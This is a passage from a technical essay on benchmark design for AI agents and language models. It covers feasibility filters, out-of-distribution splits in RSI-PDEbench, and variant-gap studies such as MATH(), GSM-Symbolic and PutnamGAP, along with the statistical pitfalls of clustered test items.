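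*PDEAgent-Bench* discards a problem if its baseline and reference differ by 5% or more. It also solves each of the 109 problems at an intermediate resolution and requires the gap to shrink with refinement. Among the problems it kept, the median ratio of the later gap to the earlier one was 0.22.

Agreement between resolutions shows that the solver is converging, but it may be converging to the wrong answer. If the designer enters the wrong temperature at the edge of a plate, every resolution will reproduce the mistake, so the reference still needs the kind of independent check described earlier.

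### Comparing the difficulty of two splits

Suppose an agent passes 90% of well-conditioned problems and 50% of poorly conditioned ones, whether or not the parameter range is familiar. If 80% of the development problems but only 20% of the test problems are well-conditioned, the agent scores 82% on the development set and 58% on the test set. The 24-point drop comes entirely from the test set's larger share of poorly conditioned problems.

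The designer can prevent this by matching each test problem to a development problem that has a similar condition number or needs a similar number of steps. If the shifted range contains no easy problems, matching is impossible, and the designer should report scores separately for each level of difficulty.

A fixed conventional solver can be used to compare the difficulty of the two splits. The designer chooses its method and settings using only the development problems, then runs it unchanged on the test problems. If the solver's pass rate falls from 95% to 70% and an agent's falls from 90% to 65%, harder problems could explain the agent's whole drop. If the agent's pass rate instead falls to 40%, the added difficulty, as measured by this solver, explains at most about half of the drop, and dependence on familiar problems becomes a more serious possibility.

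The comparison is rough, because the solver does not have to read the question or choose a method. It is also uninformative if the solver has enough computing power to pass everything. A solver that adjusts its own step size might pass every problem in both splits while taking twice as long on the shifted ones, so the designer should record its running time too. Running time can also affect the agent's score, because if halving the viscosity doubles the computation, a correct program could fail by exceeding a fixed time limit. *PDEAgent-Bench* avoids this by allowing each program three times as long as the baseline solver took on the same problem.

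### What a feasibility filter does to the claim

A feasibility filter discards drawn instances that are invalid or cannot be scored reliably. It might reject a draw if the condition number is above 1,000 or the reference solver does not converge. Such filters are often necessary, but the resulting score applies only to the kinds of instances they keep.

Suppose an agent would pass 90% of the problems in one half of the shifted range and 30% in the other half. Over the whole range, it would pass

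0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%.

If the filter discards the harder half, the measured pass rate is 90%. That figure is correct for the remaining problems, but it would be wrong to present it as the pass rate for the shifted range. Lu, Cao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *RSI-PDEbench* that their own filter limits their results in this way.

The rejection rate puts bounds on the agent's pass rate over the whole range. If the filter discards a share d of the draws and the agent passes a share p of the rest, the overall pass rate lies between (1 − d)p and (1 − d)p + d. With p = 90%, the bounds are 45% and 95% when d = 50%. When d = 2%, they are 88.2% and 90.2%, so the filter hardly affects the result.

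These bounds assume that the discarded draws were real problems. Removing a draw that has no answer doesn't bias the results, because it was never part of the intended test. But a draw on which the reference solver failed may still be solvable, and a good agent might have solved it. Authors should therefore count these two kinds of draw separately.

Filters that depend on a model's answers need particular care. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, generated 500 multiple-choice questions about a software package for solving differential equations. They wanted questions that a model can answer with the software but not without it, and they reported what happened at every stage:

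| Requirement | Rejected | Left |
|---|---|---|
| The solution script reproduces the proposed answer | 22 | 478 |
| GPT-5.4 fails without the software | 127 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 fails without the software | 95 | 256 |
| GPT-5.5 fails without the software | 121 | 135 |
| A GPT-5.5 agent succeeds with the software | 5 | 130 |
| The question is not an exact duplicate | 2 | 128 |

The screening results depended heavily on the choice of model and the order of the options. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 disagreed about 167 of the 478 questions. In an earlier screen with a fixed order, GPT-5.4 chose option C in 66% of its calls, and C was the proposed answer more often than chance would suggest. That screen rejected 260 questions as too easy, but 191 of them no longer counted as easy once Zhang and colleagues shuffled the options. The final 128 questions cannot provide a fair score for the GPT-5.5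 agent, because they include only questions it had already solved.

### What to publish about rejected draws

Authors should publish the exact filtering rule, including any limit on the condition number and the settings of the solver that applies it. They should also log every rejection with its seed and the reason. Logging is easy to overlook when the generator redraws until it finds an acceptable problem, as the flight-booking template does when two flights tie.

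Benchmark developers should report the rejection rate for each template. Across ten templates with equal numbers of draws, an overall rate of 10% could mean that each template lost a tenth of its draws, or that one lost all of its draws and the others lost none. Equal numbers of test problems per template can hide such differences, because a generator may keep drawing until it has five acceptable problems from each template, even if one needs 500 attempts.

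Authors also need to show the distribution of the parameters before and after filtering, because a filter can remove most of the shift that the split was supposed to test. Suppose the linear-system template draws ε evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold range is equally likely, and the filter rejects condition numbers above 1,000. Out of 1,000 draws for each split, the expected results are:

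| | Development | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Range of ε drawn | 0.01 to 1 | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| Rejected | 0 | About 900 |
| Range of ε kept | 0.01 to 1 | 0.004 to 0.01 |
| Median ε before filtering | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Median ε after filtering | 0.1 | 0.006 |

The benchmark's description would list values of ε down to one millionth, but the smallest value in the test set would be 0.004, less than half the smallest value in the development set.

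## Unseen equations and shifted coefficients: the case of RSI-PDEbench

RSI-PDEbench tests agents that solve differential equations. Hard-OOD, one of its three settings, combines two splits described earlier, unseen templates and new parameter ranges. RSI-PDEbench reported in November 2026 that four models, working in standard coding harnesses, passed an average of 78.6% of cases when every template was familiar and 72.9% on the out-of-distribution split. The 5.7-point gap is poor evidence of how well the agents generalise, because the two test sets differ in several other ways.

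### What the agent has to do

For the temperature u along a metal rod, a differential equation might be

u_t = κu_xx + f,

where u_t is the rate at which the temperature changes, u_xx is the curvature of the temperature along the rod, κ is a coefficient for how fast heat spreads, and f is any heating from outside, called the forcing. Anyone who knows κ, f, the starting temperatures and the temperatures at the two ends can calculate the temperature everywhere at any later time.

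In RSI-PDEbench, the agent knows neither the equation nor its coefficients. It writes a program that receives 256 sampled values of the solution, exact functions for the forcing, the starting state and the boundaries, and a library of all the equations that can occur. The program has to choose an equation, estimate its coefficients and compute the whole solution. If û is the computed solution and u the reference, it passes only if

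‖û − u‖ / ‖u‖ ≤ 0.002,

both over the whole period and at the final moment. The bars stand for overall size, so a solution with a typical value of 100 degrees allows a typical error of 0.2 degrees. One equation has a looser limit of 0.05 because its reference solution is less accurate.

The agent has up to two hours for each of three groups of equations, during which it can experiment on training cases and submit up to 30 versions of its program for validation. Lu and colleagues then freeze the program and run it on hidden cases. The agent never works on these cases itself, so the score depends on what it prepared for, and it cannot adapt to unexpected cases.

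### The three settings

The public release has 1,001 cases from 42 templates, which cover 22 classes of equation. Each template is an equation with a recipe for its coefficients, forcing and starting state. Several templates can share an equation; for example, five use the one-dimensional Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves.

| Setting | Templates | Development cases | Hidden test cases | Noise in the samples |
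|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 42 | 84 | 210 | None |
| Noisy | 24 | 40 | 160 | 50% |
| Hard-OOD | 39 | 40 | 278 | 1% |

Full has five hidden cases per template, generated from a secret seed. Noisy uses public cases that were easiest for a set of fixed programs, so that failures are mostly due to the noise.

Lu and colleagues drew the development cases for Hard-OOD from 20 templates. Of the 278 test cases, 188 come from 19 templates not used in development. The other 90 come from the development templates, but their coefficients lie in the opposite half of the range from those used in development. Two of the 20 development templates have no coefficient that can be shifted this way, so they supply none of the 90 cases.

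"Unseen" has a narrow meaning here. The library still lists the unseen equations and the instructions mention both kinds of shift, so an agent can write a solver for every equation in the library and invent its own practice cases. An unseen template may also use the same equation as a familiar one, with a different starting state. Equations such as Burgers' and Maxwell's are certainly in models' training data, so the split is much less out of distribution for the model than for the program's development.

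### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar cases

The standard harnesses were Claude Code for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1. Lu and colleagues call these "native" harnesses to distinguish them from their own, RSI-PDE.

| Model in its native harness | Full (210 cases) | Shifted coefficients (90) | Unseen templates (188) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 193 (91.9%) | 84 (93.3%) | 161 (85.6%) |
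| GPT-5.5 | 95 (45.2%) | 37 (41.1%) | 44 (23.4%) |
| GPT-6.1 | 189 (90.0%) | 86 (95.6%) | 175 (93.1%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 183 (87.1%) | 90 (100%) | 134 (71.3%) |

Three of the four models did better on shifted coefficients than on Full, and GPT-6.1 did better on unseen templates too. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to have helped them, so parts of Hard-OOD are probably easier than Full.

The single-attempt results support the same conclusion. Each model also wrote its programs in one response per group, with no chance to test or repair them. These programs passed 28.7% of Full and 37.2% of Hard-OOD on average. The models had not adjusted them to the development cases by trial and error, so whether a template was familiar should have had little effect on the pass rate. GPT-5.5 was the exception, passing less of Hard-OOD (15.1%) than of Full (18.2%).

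The single-attempt programs can serve as a rough baseline for difficulty. On unseen templates, Opus 5.5 failed 100 of the 188 cases with a single attempt and 27 in Claude Code, so working in the harness removed 73% of the failures. The same calculation for the other results gives:

| Share of single-attempt failures removed | Full | Shifted coefficients | Unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 88% | 87% | 73% |
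| GPT-5.5 | 33% | 35% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 | 84% | 91% | 87% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 82% | 100% | 58% |

Testing and repair helped every model at least about as much on shifted coefficients as on Full. On unseen templates, they helped three of the models clearly less, and GPT-5.5 hardly at all. We would expect this if those agents had partly fitted their programs to the development templates, but GPT-6.1 shows no sign of having done so.

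I would not put much weight on the exact percentages, though.

The baseline is crude. In the record of Opus 5.5's single attempt at Hard-OOD, the program returned a solution in 133 cases, and all of them passed. The other 145 cases failed, probably because the code was incomplete or did not run, which depends only loosely on how hard the equations are.

### Noise and exact inputs

The samples in Hard-OOD contain 1% noise, while those in Full contain none. This noise is five times the permitted error of 0.2%, so a program cannot pass by joining up the samples. But fitting one coefficient to 256 samples averages the noise and reduces its effect by a factof about √256 = 16, which leaves an error of roughly 0.06%, well within the limit. With 50% noise, the same averaging leaves an error of about 3%, far above the limit.

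Yet programs passed many of the Noisy cases, some with very small errors. GPT-6.1 in the RSI-PDE harness had a median error of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Samples with 50% noise are not precise enough to produce an error that small, so the program must have used exact information, most likely the functions for the forcing, starting state and boundaries.

In the metal rod example, suppose the true solution is u = e^(−t) cos x and κ = 0.3, which makes the forcing f = −0.7e^(−t) cos x. At the rod's end x = 0 and time 0, the boundary function gives u_t = −1, the starting state gives u_xx = −1, and the forcing is −0.7. The equation becomes −1 = −κ − 0.7, so the program can find κ = 0.3 exactly without using any samples.

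Lu and colleagues mention one program that checks its coefficients against the forcing and starting state. This is a sensible use of the available information, but it weakens the coefficient test, because a program that can calculate κ this way will do so equally well in either half of the range. This may be why the scores on shifted coefficients are so high.

### When several equations fit the same samples

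An equation is identifiable from a set of data if it is the only candidate that fits them. Many solutions fit more than one candidate. For example, u = e^(x+2t) satisfies u_t = 2u (growth), u_t = 2u_x (movement) and u_t = 2u_xx (diffusion). More samples of this solution would not distinguish them, because u, u_x and u_xx are equal everywhere.

Rudy, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations*, give a more realistic case. The Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow-water waves,

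u_t + 6uu_x + u_xxx = 0,

allows a single hump that keeps its shape and travels at a constant speed c. The same hump satisfies the much simpler equation u_t + cu_x = 0, and their method, which prefers equations with few terms, chose the simpler one. Data from two humps of different heights resolved the ambiguity. Taller humps travel faster, so the simple equation would need two values of c, while the Korteweg–de Vries equation fits both humps unchanged.

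A linear equation is unique if and only if none of the candidate terms is a weighted sum of the others. *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok, 2024) extends this criterion to noisy data. Noise makes uniqueness harder to judge because it can make identical terms look slightly different, and with enough noise no method can decide. In tests on four linear equations, the paper's method recognised unique equations at noise levels approaching 10⁻¹, but recognised ambiguous ones only up to about 10⁻⁵.

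The range of candidates also matters. Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, prove that if the candidates include every smooth law of a certain broad class, a finite number of recordings cannot identify a system that conserves some quantity. For example, a frictionless pendulum's energy E stays at some value E₀ throughout a swing, so adding a term multiplied by (E − E₀) to its equation changes nothing on that swing but gives wrong predictions for swings with a different energy. A short list of candidates can remove this ambiguity.

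RSI-PDEbench has such a list, and the exact input functions rule out further candidates, but Lu and colleagues accept that several equations or coefficients may fit the same samples, especially at 50% noise. A program can still pass despite this ambiguity, because the benchmark grades only the computed solution. For a single hump, a program that chose the simple equation and got c right would compute the correct wave. Ambiguity would cause a failure only if the rival equations' solutions matched at the samples, within the noise, but differed elsewhere by more than the tolerance.

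So a pass does not prove that the program found the right equation, and some failures may have been unavoidable. If the 19 unseen templates include more of these lookalikes than the familiar ones do, programs will score lower on them for a reason unrelated to familiarity. Lu and colleagues did not measure how often programs recovered the true coefficients.

### Template mix, the filter and single runs

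Full gives all 42 templates equal weight. Hard-OOD leaves out three, and has about ten cases for each unseen template and five for each familiar template that it shifts. A program that can never solve three of the templates loses 7% of the cases in Full. In Hard-OOD, it loses none if those are the three left out, and about 11% if all three are unseen templates.

The template mix also makes the scores less certain than they would be with 188 independent cases, because cases from the same template tend to pass or fail together. If they always did, Opus 5.5's 85.6% would amount to solving about 16 of 19 templates, with a standard error of 8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for 188 independent cases. Opus 5.5 scored 6.3 points lower on unseen templates than on Full.

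The effect of the feasibility filter is also unknown. The filter restricts the draw differently from problem to problem, and the paper gives no rejection rates that could be used to bound the effect.

Most of the results come from one development run each. The exception is Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on Full, where three runs passed between 187 and 198 cases. That range of 5.2 percentage points is larger than the 3.8-point gap between the model's scores on Full and on Hard-OOD as a whole. GPT-6.1's apparent advantage on unfamiliar problems is equally uncertain, because an earlier run in Codex passed 199 Full cases, or 94.8%, slightly above the model's 93.9% on Hard-OOD.

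Such variation is normal for agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen.

The benchmark's maintainers are another source of leakage. The agents could not see hidden test results while they worked, but the maintainers had inspected benchmark results when making design choices, including rules for using known physical functions. Lu and colleagues therefore call their record "developmental rather than an untouched holdout estimate". This probably matters most when comparing harnesses, because the same team designed the benchmark and RSI-PDE, the harness that raised the Hard-OOD average from 72.9% to 76.9%. It matters less when comparing one native harness across the two settings.

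### Runs that would separate difficulty from unfamiliarity

Hard-OOD has no test cases with familiar templates and familiar coefficients. Adding 90 of these, from the same 18 templates and with the same 1% noise, would be the easiest improvement. Lu and colleagues could run the existing frozen programs on them, so no agent would have to repeat its development. If a program passed more of these than of the shifted cases, the reason would be either that the shifted coefficients were unfamiliar or that their half of the range was harder. Developing a second program on the opposite half would distinguish these explanations.

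Unseen templates need a similar exchange. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing machine-learning models under changed conditions, isolates the effect of a shift by keeping the test set fixed and changing the training data. In practice, this means training one model on the usual data and another on a mixture that includes some data like the test set, then testing both on the same examples. On satellite images, the model trained on the mixture scored 48.6% on the worst-performing region, and the other model scored 32.3%. The difficulty of the test images cannot explain this gap, because both models were tested on the same ones.

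For RSI-PDEbench, one group of agents could develop programs on template set A and another on set B, with every program then tested on both. Invented scores show how to read the result:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Developed on A | 95% | 80% |
| Developed on B | 85% | 90% |

Programs developed on A score 80% on B, 15 points lower than on A. Programs developed on B score 90% there, so familiarity accounts for 10 of the 15 points. The other 5 points reflect B's greater difficulty. All templates that share an equation should go into the same set, so that the unseen set has new equations as well as new templates.

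Each arrangement needs several runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of software-repair tasks in which detecting a 2-point improvement took about nine runs and a 1-point improvement about 36. The three Opus 5.5 runs on Full suggest a standard deviation of about 3 points. If that is right, detecting a 4-point difference would take about ten runs of each arrangement. A Hard-OOD run with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code cost $18.86 in model fees, so 20 runs would cost less than $400. The maintainers should fix a fresh draw of hidden cases in advance and not inspect it until every program is frozen.

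To help explain the failures, the evaluators could record whether each program chose the right equation and coefficients, and rerun the failed cases with the true equation supplied. A program that then passes had trouble identifying the equation, while one that still fails has a faulty or inaccurate solver.

None of these runs would test how an agent handles an equation it could not prepare for. To test that, the designers would have to leave the equation out of the library during development, reveal it only at the test, and let the agent write a new solver then.

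## Measuring the gap between original and varied problems

RSI-PDEbench's familiar and unfamiliar test sets contain different mixes of problems, so a gap between their scores is harder to interpret than a gap between scores on original problems and on new versions of those same problems.

The variant gap is a system's score on the original problems minus its score on varied versions of them. If A_orig and A_var are the two scores, then

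gap in percentage points = A_orig − A_var,

relative gap = (A_orig − A_var) / A_orig.

A fall from 90% to 81% can be measured as 9 points or as 10% of the original score. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) reports that changing the setting of competition problems lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 14.9 points, from 78.4% to 63.5%, and GPT-4o's by only 3.4 points, from 6.5% to 3.0%. But Gemini lost about a fifth of its original score, and GPT-4o about half. Readers can work out either measure if a paper gives both the original and varied scores.

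### MATH() and the rule that every version must be solved

Some of the largest published gaps come from MATH(), an early set of templates for school competition problems. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, M B Srivastava and colleagues (2024) turned 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in the MATH benchmark into templates and generated three new versions of each. They found relative gaps of 58% to 80% in the 13 models they tested, and proposed reading the gap as a scale from 0 (true reasoning) to 100 (full memorisation).

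However, they counted a problem as solved only if the model solved the original and all three new versions. A model that has memorised nothing and solves any version of any problem with probability 0.9 would score 90% on the originals, but would solve all four versions only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. Its relative gap would be 1 − 0.9³ = 27% without any memorisation. With a probability of 0.75, the gap would be 58%, the same as GPT-4's.

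The counting rule probably isn't the main reason for GPT-4's gap. A model with a 0.75 chance of solving each version would have a gap of 25% after one redraw and 44% after two, but Srivastava and colleagues found that GPT-4's gap was already close to its final size after one. GPT-4 mostly either solved every version of a problem or failed as soon as the problem changed. Memorising the original problems would produce this pattern, but so would new versions that are faulty or much harder.

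At least one published template is faulty. The original problem has two spinners labelled with single-digit numbers and asks for the probability that their product is a two-digit even number. The template can draw labels of up to five digits, and it can list up to nine labels for a spinner that the question's fixed wording describes as having four sections. GPT-4 solved the original and answered "NO SOLUTION" to all three new versions. Srivastava and colleagues took this to mean that its success on the original was spurious, but a contradiction in the question would explain the answer at least as well.

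Problems that could not be varied also distort the result, in the opposite direction. GPT-4 solved 1,299 original problems and kept credit for 541, but 239 of those 541 had no new versions. Of the 1,060 solved problems that did have new versions, GPT-4 solved every version of only 302, a loss of 72%.

### Redrawing only the problems a model has solved

A second bias in MATH() is that a model gets no credit for a problem it fails in its original form, even if it solves the varied versions. The gap therefore cannot be negative, and chance alone makes it positive.

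Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving any version of each problem in a set of 100. It solves about 50 of the originals. If a researcher tests new versions of only those 50, the model solves about 25 of them, and its success rate seems to fall from 100% to 50%. But it would also solve new versions of about 25 of the problems it failed at first, so its score over all 100 problems is about 50% both times.

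Real results show the same effect. In one test, Hao and colleagues changed only the variable names in 1,051 problems, replacing them with descriptive English words. After the change, the 18 models tested failed 30% of the problems they had originally solved. But their average score fell only from 28.3% to 27.5%, because they also solved nearly as many problems that they had failed before. Retesting only the originally solved problems would have shown a large drop, even though the renaming barely changed the average score.

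The remedy is to vary every original problem, whether or not the model solved it, and to count both the problems it solves only in the original form and those it solves only in the varied form. The published MATH() data doesn't allow this, because Srivastava and colleagues chose which problems to convert based on whether any of their models had solved them.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known study of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), avoids both problems. The team, mostly from Apple, randomly picked 100 test problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems. They turned each problem into a template and generated 50 versions with new names and numbers. The resulting 5,000 questions form 50 sets, each with one question from every template.

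They checked that each template reproduced the original answer when given the original values, and read ten versions of each. After testing 25 models, they reviewed any question that fewer than two had answered correctly. Every prompt included eight worked examples.

GSM-Symbolic then makes the problems harder by adding one or two clauses, such as a discount on phone bills above $10. The last test adds a sentence that looks relevant but should not affect the answer. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

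| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 35.5% | 20.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that every model did worse on the new versions of GSM8K questions, although their results show o1-mini doing slightly better. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. They suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into training data. They also drew a much broader conclusion, that current models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data.

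The results in the table support some of these claims better than others. Only the column for new names and numbers tests for memorised answers. The added clauses make the problems longer and harder, so any solver that sometimes makes mistakes can be expected to score lower. GPT-4o's 32-point loss on the irrelevant sentence attracted the most attention, but the model had almost no gap when only the names and numbers changed.

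### Why 5,000 versions are not 5,000 independent tests

The gap for Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, is 11.6 points. Whether chance could explain it depends on how many independent tests each score is based on.

As in RSI-PDEbench, versions from the same template tend to pass or fail together, so they provide less information than separate problems would. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, the factor by which such grouping increases the variance of an average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for groups of equal size B:

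design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1).

Here ρ is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between groups. With 50 versions per template, the design effect is 1 + 49ρ.

| ρ | Design effect | Independent problems that 5,000 versions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | About 850 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | About 200 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 |

The published results are enough to estimate ρ for Phi-2. Its score had a standard deviation of 3.56 points across the 50 sets. If every answer were an independent coin toss with a 41.4% chance of success, the standard deviation for 100 questions would be

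√(0.414 × 0.586 / 100) = 4.93 points.

Each set has one question from every template, so scores differ between sets only because of chance variation within templates. This variation makes up (3.56 / 4.93)² = 52% of the variance, and differences between templates make up the other 48%. With ρ = 0.48, the design effect is about 24.5, so the 5,000 answers give about as much information as 200 independent ones. The standard error of the 41.4% score is therefore 3.4 points, not the 0.7 points it would be if all 5,000 answers were independent.

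*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard errors were three times as large when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage.

The calculation also applies to the variation between sets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking. Phi-2's scores varied less than coin tosses would have. Any solver that makes occasional mistakes will score somewhat differently from set to set, whether or not it has memorised anything.

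### Comparing each original with its own versions

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the gaps were real by comparing the 50 set scores with the original score, which they treated as exact. For Phi-2, the standard error of the average is then 3.56/√50 = 0.5 points, so a gap of 11.6 points, or 23 standard errors, looks far too large to be chance.

But the original score comes from only 100 answers and has a standard error of about 5 points. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) therefore argued for a test that treats both scores as uncertain. The combined standard error is √(5² + 3.4²), or about 6 points, which makes the gap 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

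This second calculation is too pessimistic, because it treats the originals and their versions as unrelated problems. A hard template lowers both scores, and comparing each original with its own versions removes that shared difficulty. In general,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so the more closely two sets of results move together, the less uncertain their difference is. Miller recommends such paired comparisons for two models that answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to one model that answers two versions of each question.

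For Phi-2, pairing leaves only the random variation within templates, which reduces the standard error to about 3.6 points. The gap is then 3.2 standard errors, which is good evidence that it is real. This standard error is approximate because calculating it exactly requires the results for each question. It would be larger if the gap varied a lot between templates.

Drawing 500 versions of each problem instead of 50 would barely reduce the error, because the study would still have only 100 original problems. Using 400 original problems would halve the error.

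In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a school arithmetic problem always solves it, whatever names it uses, so any inconsistency is evidence against understanding. This is a defensible standard for reliability, but it does not help to identify memorisation, because a solver that occasionally drops a digit would also fail it.

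### The 2026 re-analysis

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the main GSM-Symbolic test on 20 of the 25 models. For each model, they fitted

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × variant + u_template,

where P is the probability of a correct answer and "variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version. The term u_template, called a random intercept, gives each template its own difficulty. The coefficient β₁ then measures the effect of changing the problem after allowing for the fact that some templates are harder than others. To estimate the uncertainty, they refitted the model up to 2,000 times on random selections of whole templates.

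The effect was statistically significant for eight of the 20 models, before correcting for multiple tests. This undermines the claim of a drop in every model, but it does not show that the other 12 had no gap. With a standard error like Phi-2's, a test would detect a true 5-point gap less than a third of the time.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had dismissed this as a cause of the gap because the models they checked were nearly perfect at arithmetic with numbers of that size. One model, Gemma2-9B, got 98.9% of its calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions.

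However, small differences add up over a whole solution. If a problem takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, those rates give accuracies of 95.7% and 93.4%, a gap of 2.3 points from arithmetic errors alone.

To measure the effect, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. A question with the numbers 12 and 40 has a load of 2.7, and one with 120 and 400 has a load of 4.7. When they added this load to the equation, the gap was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Larger numbers may therefore explain half of the remaining cases, although some gap could remain in those models without being significant.

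When the worked examples in the prompt were Python functions, so that a computer did the arithmetic, Phi-2's gap was no longer significant, which suggests that the model had trouble with calculation. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the gap was significant only with the standard GSM8K prompt, and number load did not explain it. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for these two models' gaps except patterns learned from training data.

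Their study tests only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none of the 20 is recent. It also leaves out the irrelevant sentences, which produced the largest drops.

### Were the irrelevant sentences irrelevant?

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) replicated that part with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions containing irrelevant sentences, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new irrelevant sentences for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable.

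On these 945 questions, the drop in the replication was about as large as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added sentence was truly irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed. One sentence that passed mentions unpaid days off in February when the question is about a later month. One that failed says an item was on sale last month for a different price, which a reasonable reader might take into account. On the 117 questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

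This suggests the models were mostly making a sensible guess about why someone would mention the extra fact. With only 117 questions, the test could easily miss a loss of 3 or 4 points, but not one of 30 points.

A bigger weakness is that a language model chose those 117. The same sentences may confuse both this auditor and the models under test, in which case the filter would remove real failures along with the ambiguous questions. A second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the sentences, while the first kept 12%, and the two agreed only modestly. The drop was indistinguishable from zero on either selection, which is reassuring, but people should judge the sentences too.

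The replication also cannot show that Apple's own sentences were ambiguous, and some of the published examples are clear. One question gives today's prices, adds that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. o1-preview calculated last year's total. It plainly misread the question, but this error has little to do with having seen the original problem.

### Competition problems with new names and new settings

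School arithmetic is now too easy to reveal much about strong models. PutnamGAP, a collection by Hao and colleagues, applies the same idea to all 1,051 problems of the Putnam competition from 1938 to 2024. Some of its five new versions of each problem change only the names, while others change the substance.

Four of the versions change only the names of variables and parameters. The new names may be descriptive, unrelated or misleading, or they may be random strings of letters. A volume V might become "surfacearea" or "mnbvcxza", while the mathematics and the answer stay the same.

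The fifth version changes the setting and usually the numbers, which changes the answer, but it keeps the plan of the solution. For example, the task in a 1938 problem is to find the best proportions of a buoy with two conical ends. In the new version, the buoy is a single cone. Both problems are solved by writing formulas for the volume and surface area, eliminating one variable and finding the maximum.

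| Model | Original | Random letters as names | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| Average of 18 models | 28.3% | 25.1% | 18.3% |

Changing a problem's setting lowers scores about three times as much as substituting random names. Hao and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of these models is carrying a plan over to a changed setting. But the problems with new settings are often harder. For example, the original buoy problem has a neat answer, a ratio of 2√5/5, while the new version leads to a cubic equation whose solution is about 1.552.

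To check whether the new versions were harder, the researchers asked a language model to compare the difficulty of each pair without telling it which problem was the original. It rated 487 of the new versions as harder, 27 as easier and 537 as equally hard. The average gap was only 3.4 points on the pairs rated equally hard, which implies a gap of about 17 points on the rest. The added difficulty therefore seems to account for much of the overall gap, though the model's ratings are only a rough guide.

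Memorised answers are not an obvious explanation for the 3.4-point gap. Hao and colleagues transcribed most of the older problems from scanned books, and they argue that accurate digital copies were rarely available for training. If they are right, most models had little chance to memorise those problems. Another possible explanation is that some of the new versions are faulty. Five copies of o3 had to approve each one twice in a row, and the researchers estimate the chance of a flawed problem getting through at less than one in ten billion. That estimate assumes the copies' errors are independent, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. A manual check of a tenth of the problems found no serious errors.

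PutnamGAP also shows a trade-off in designing such tests. Renaming variables hardly affects the difficulty, but a memorised answer stays correct, as it does in most of Putnam-AXIOM's variations. A new setting makes that answer useless but may change the difficulty. The most informative versions, which have a different answer and the same measured difficulty, are the hardest to produce.

### Searching for hard versions

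All these studies test whatever versions the generator produces. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) instead search each template for versions that are difficult for a model, while keeping the solution steps the same.

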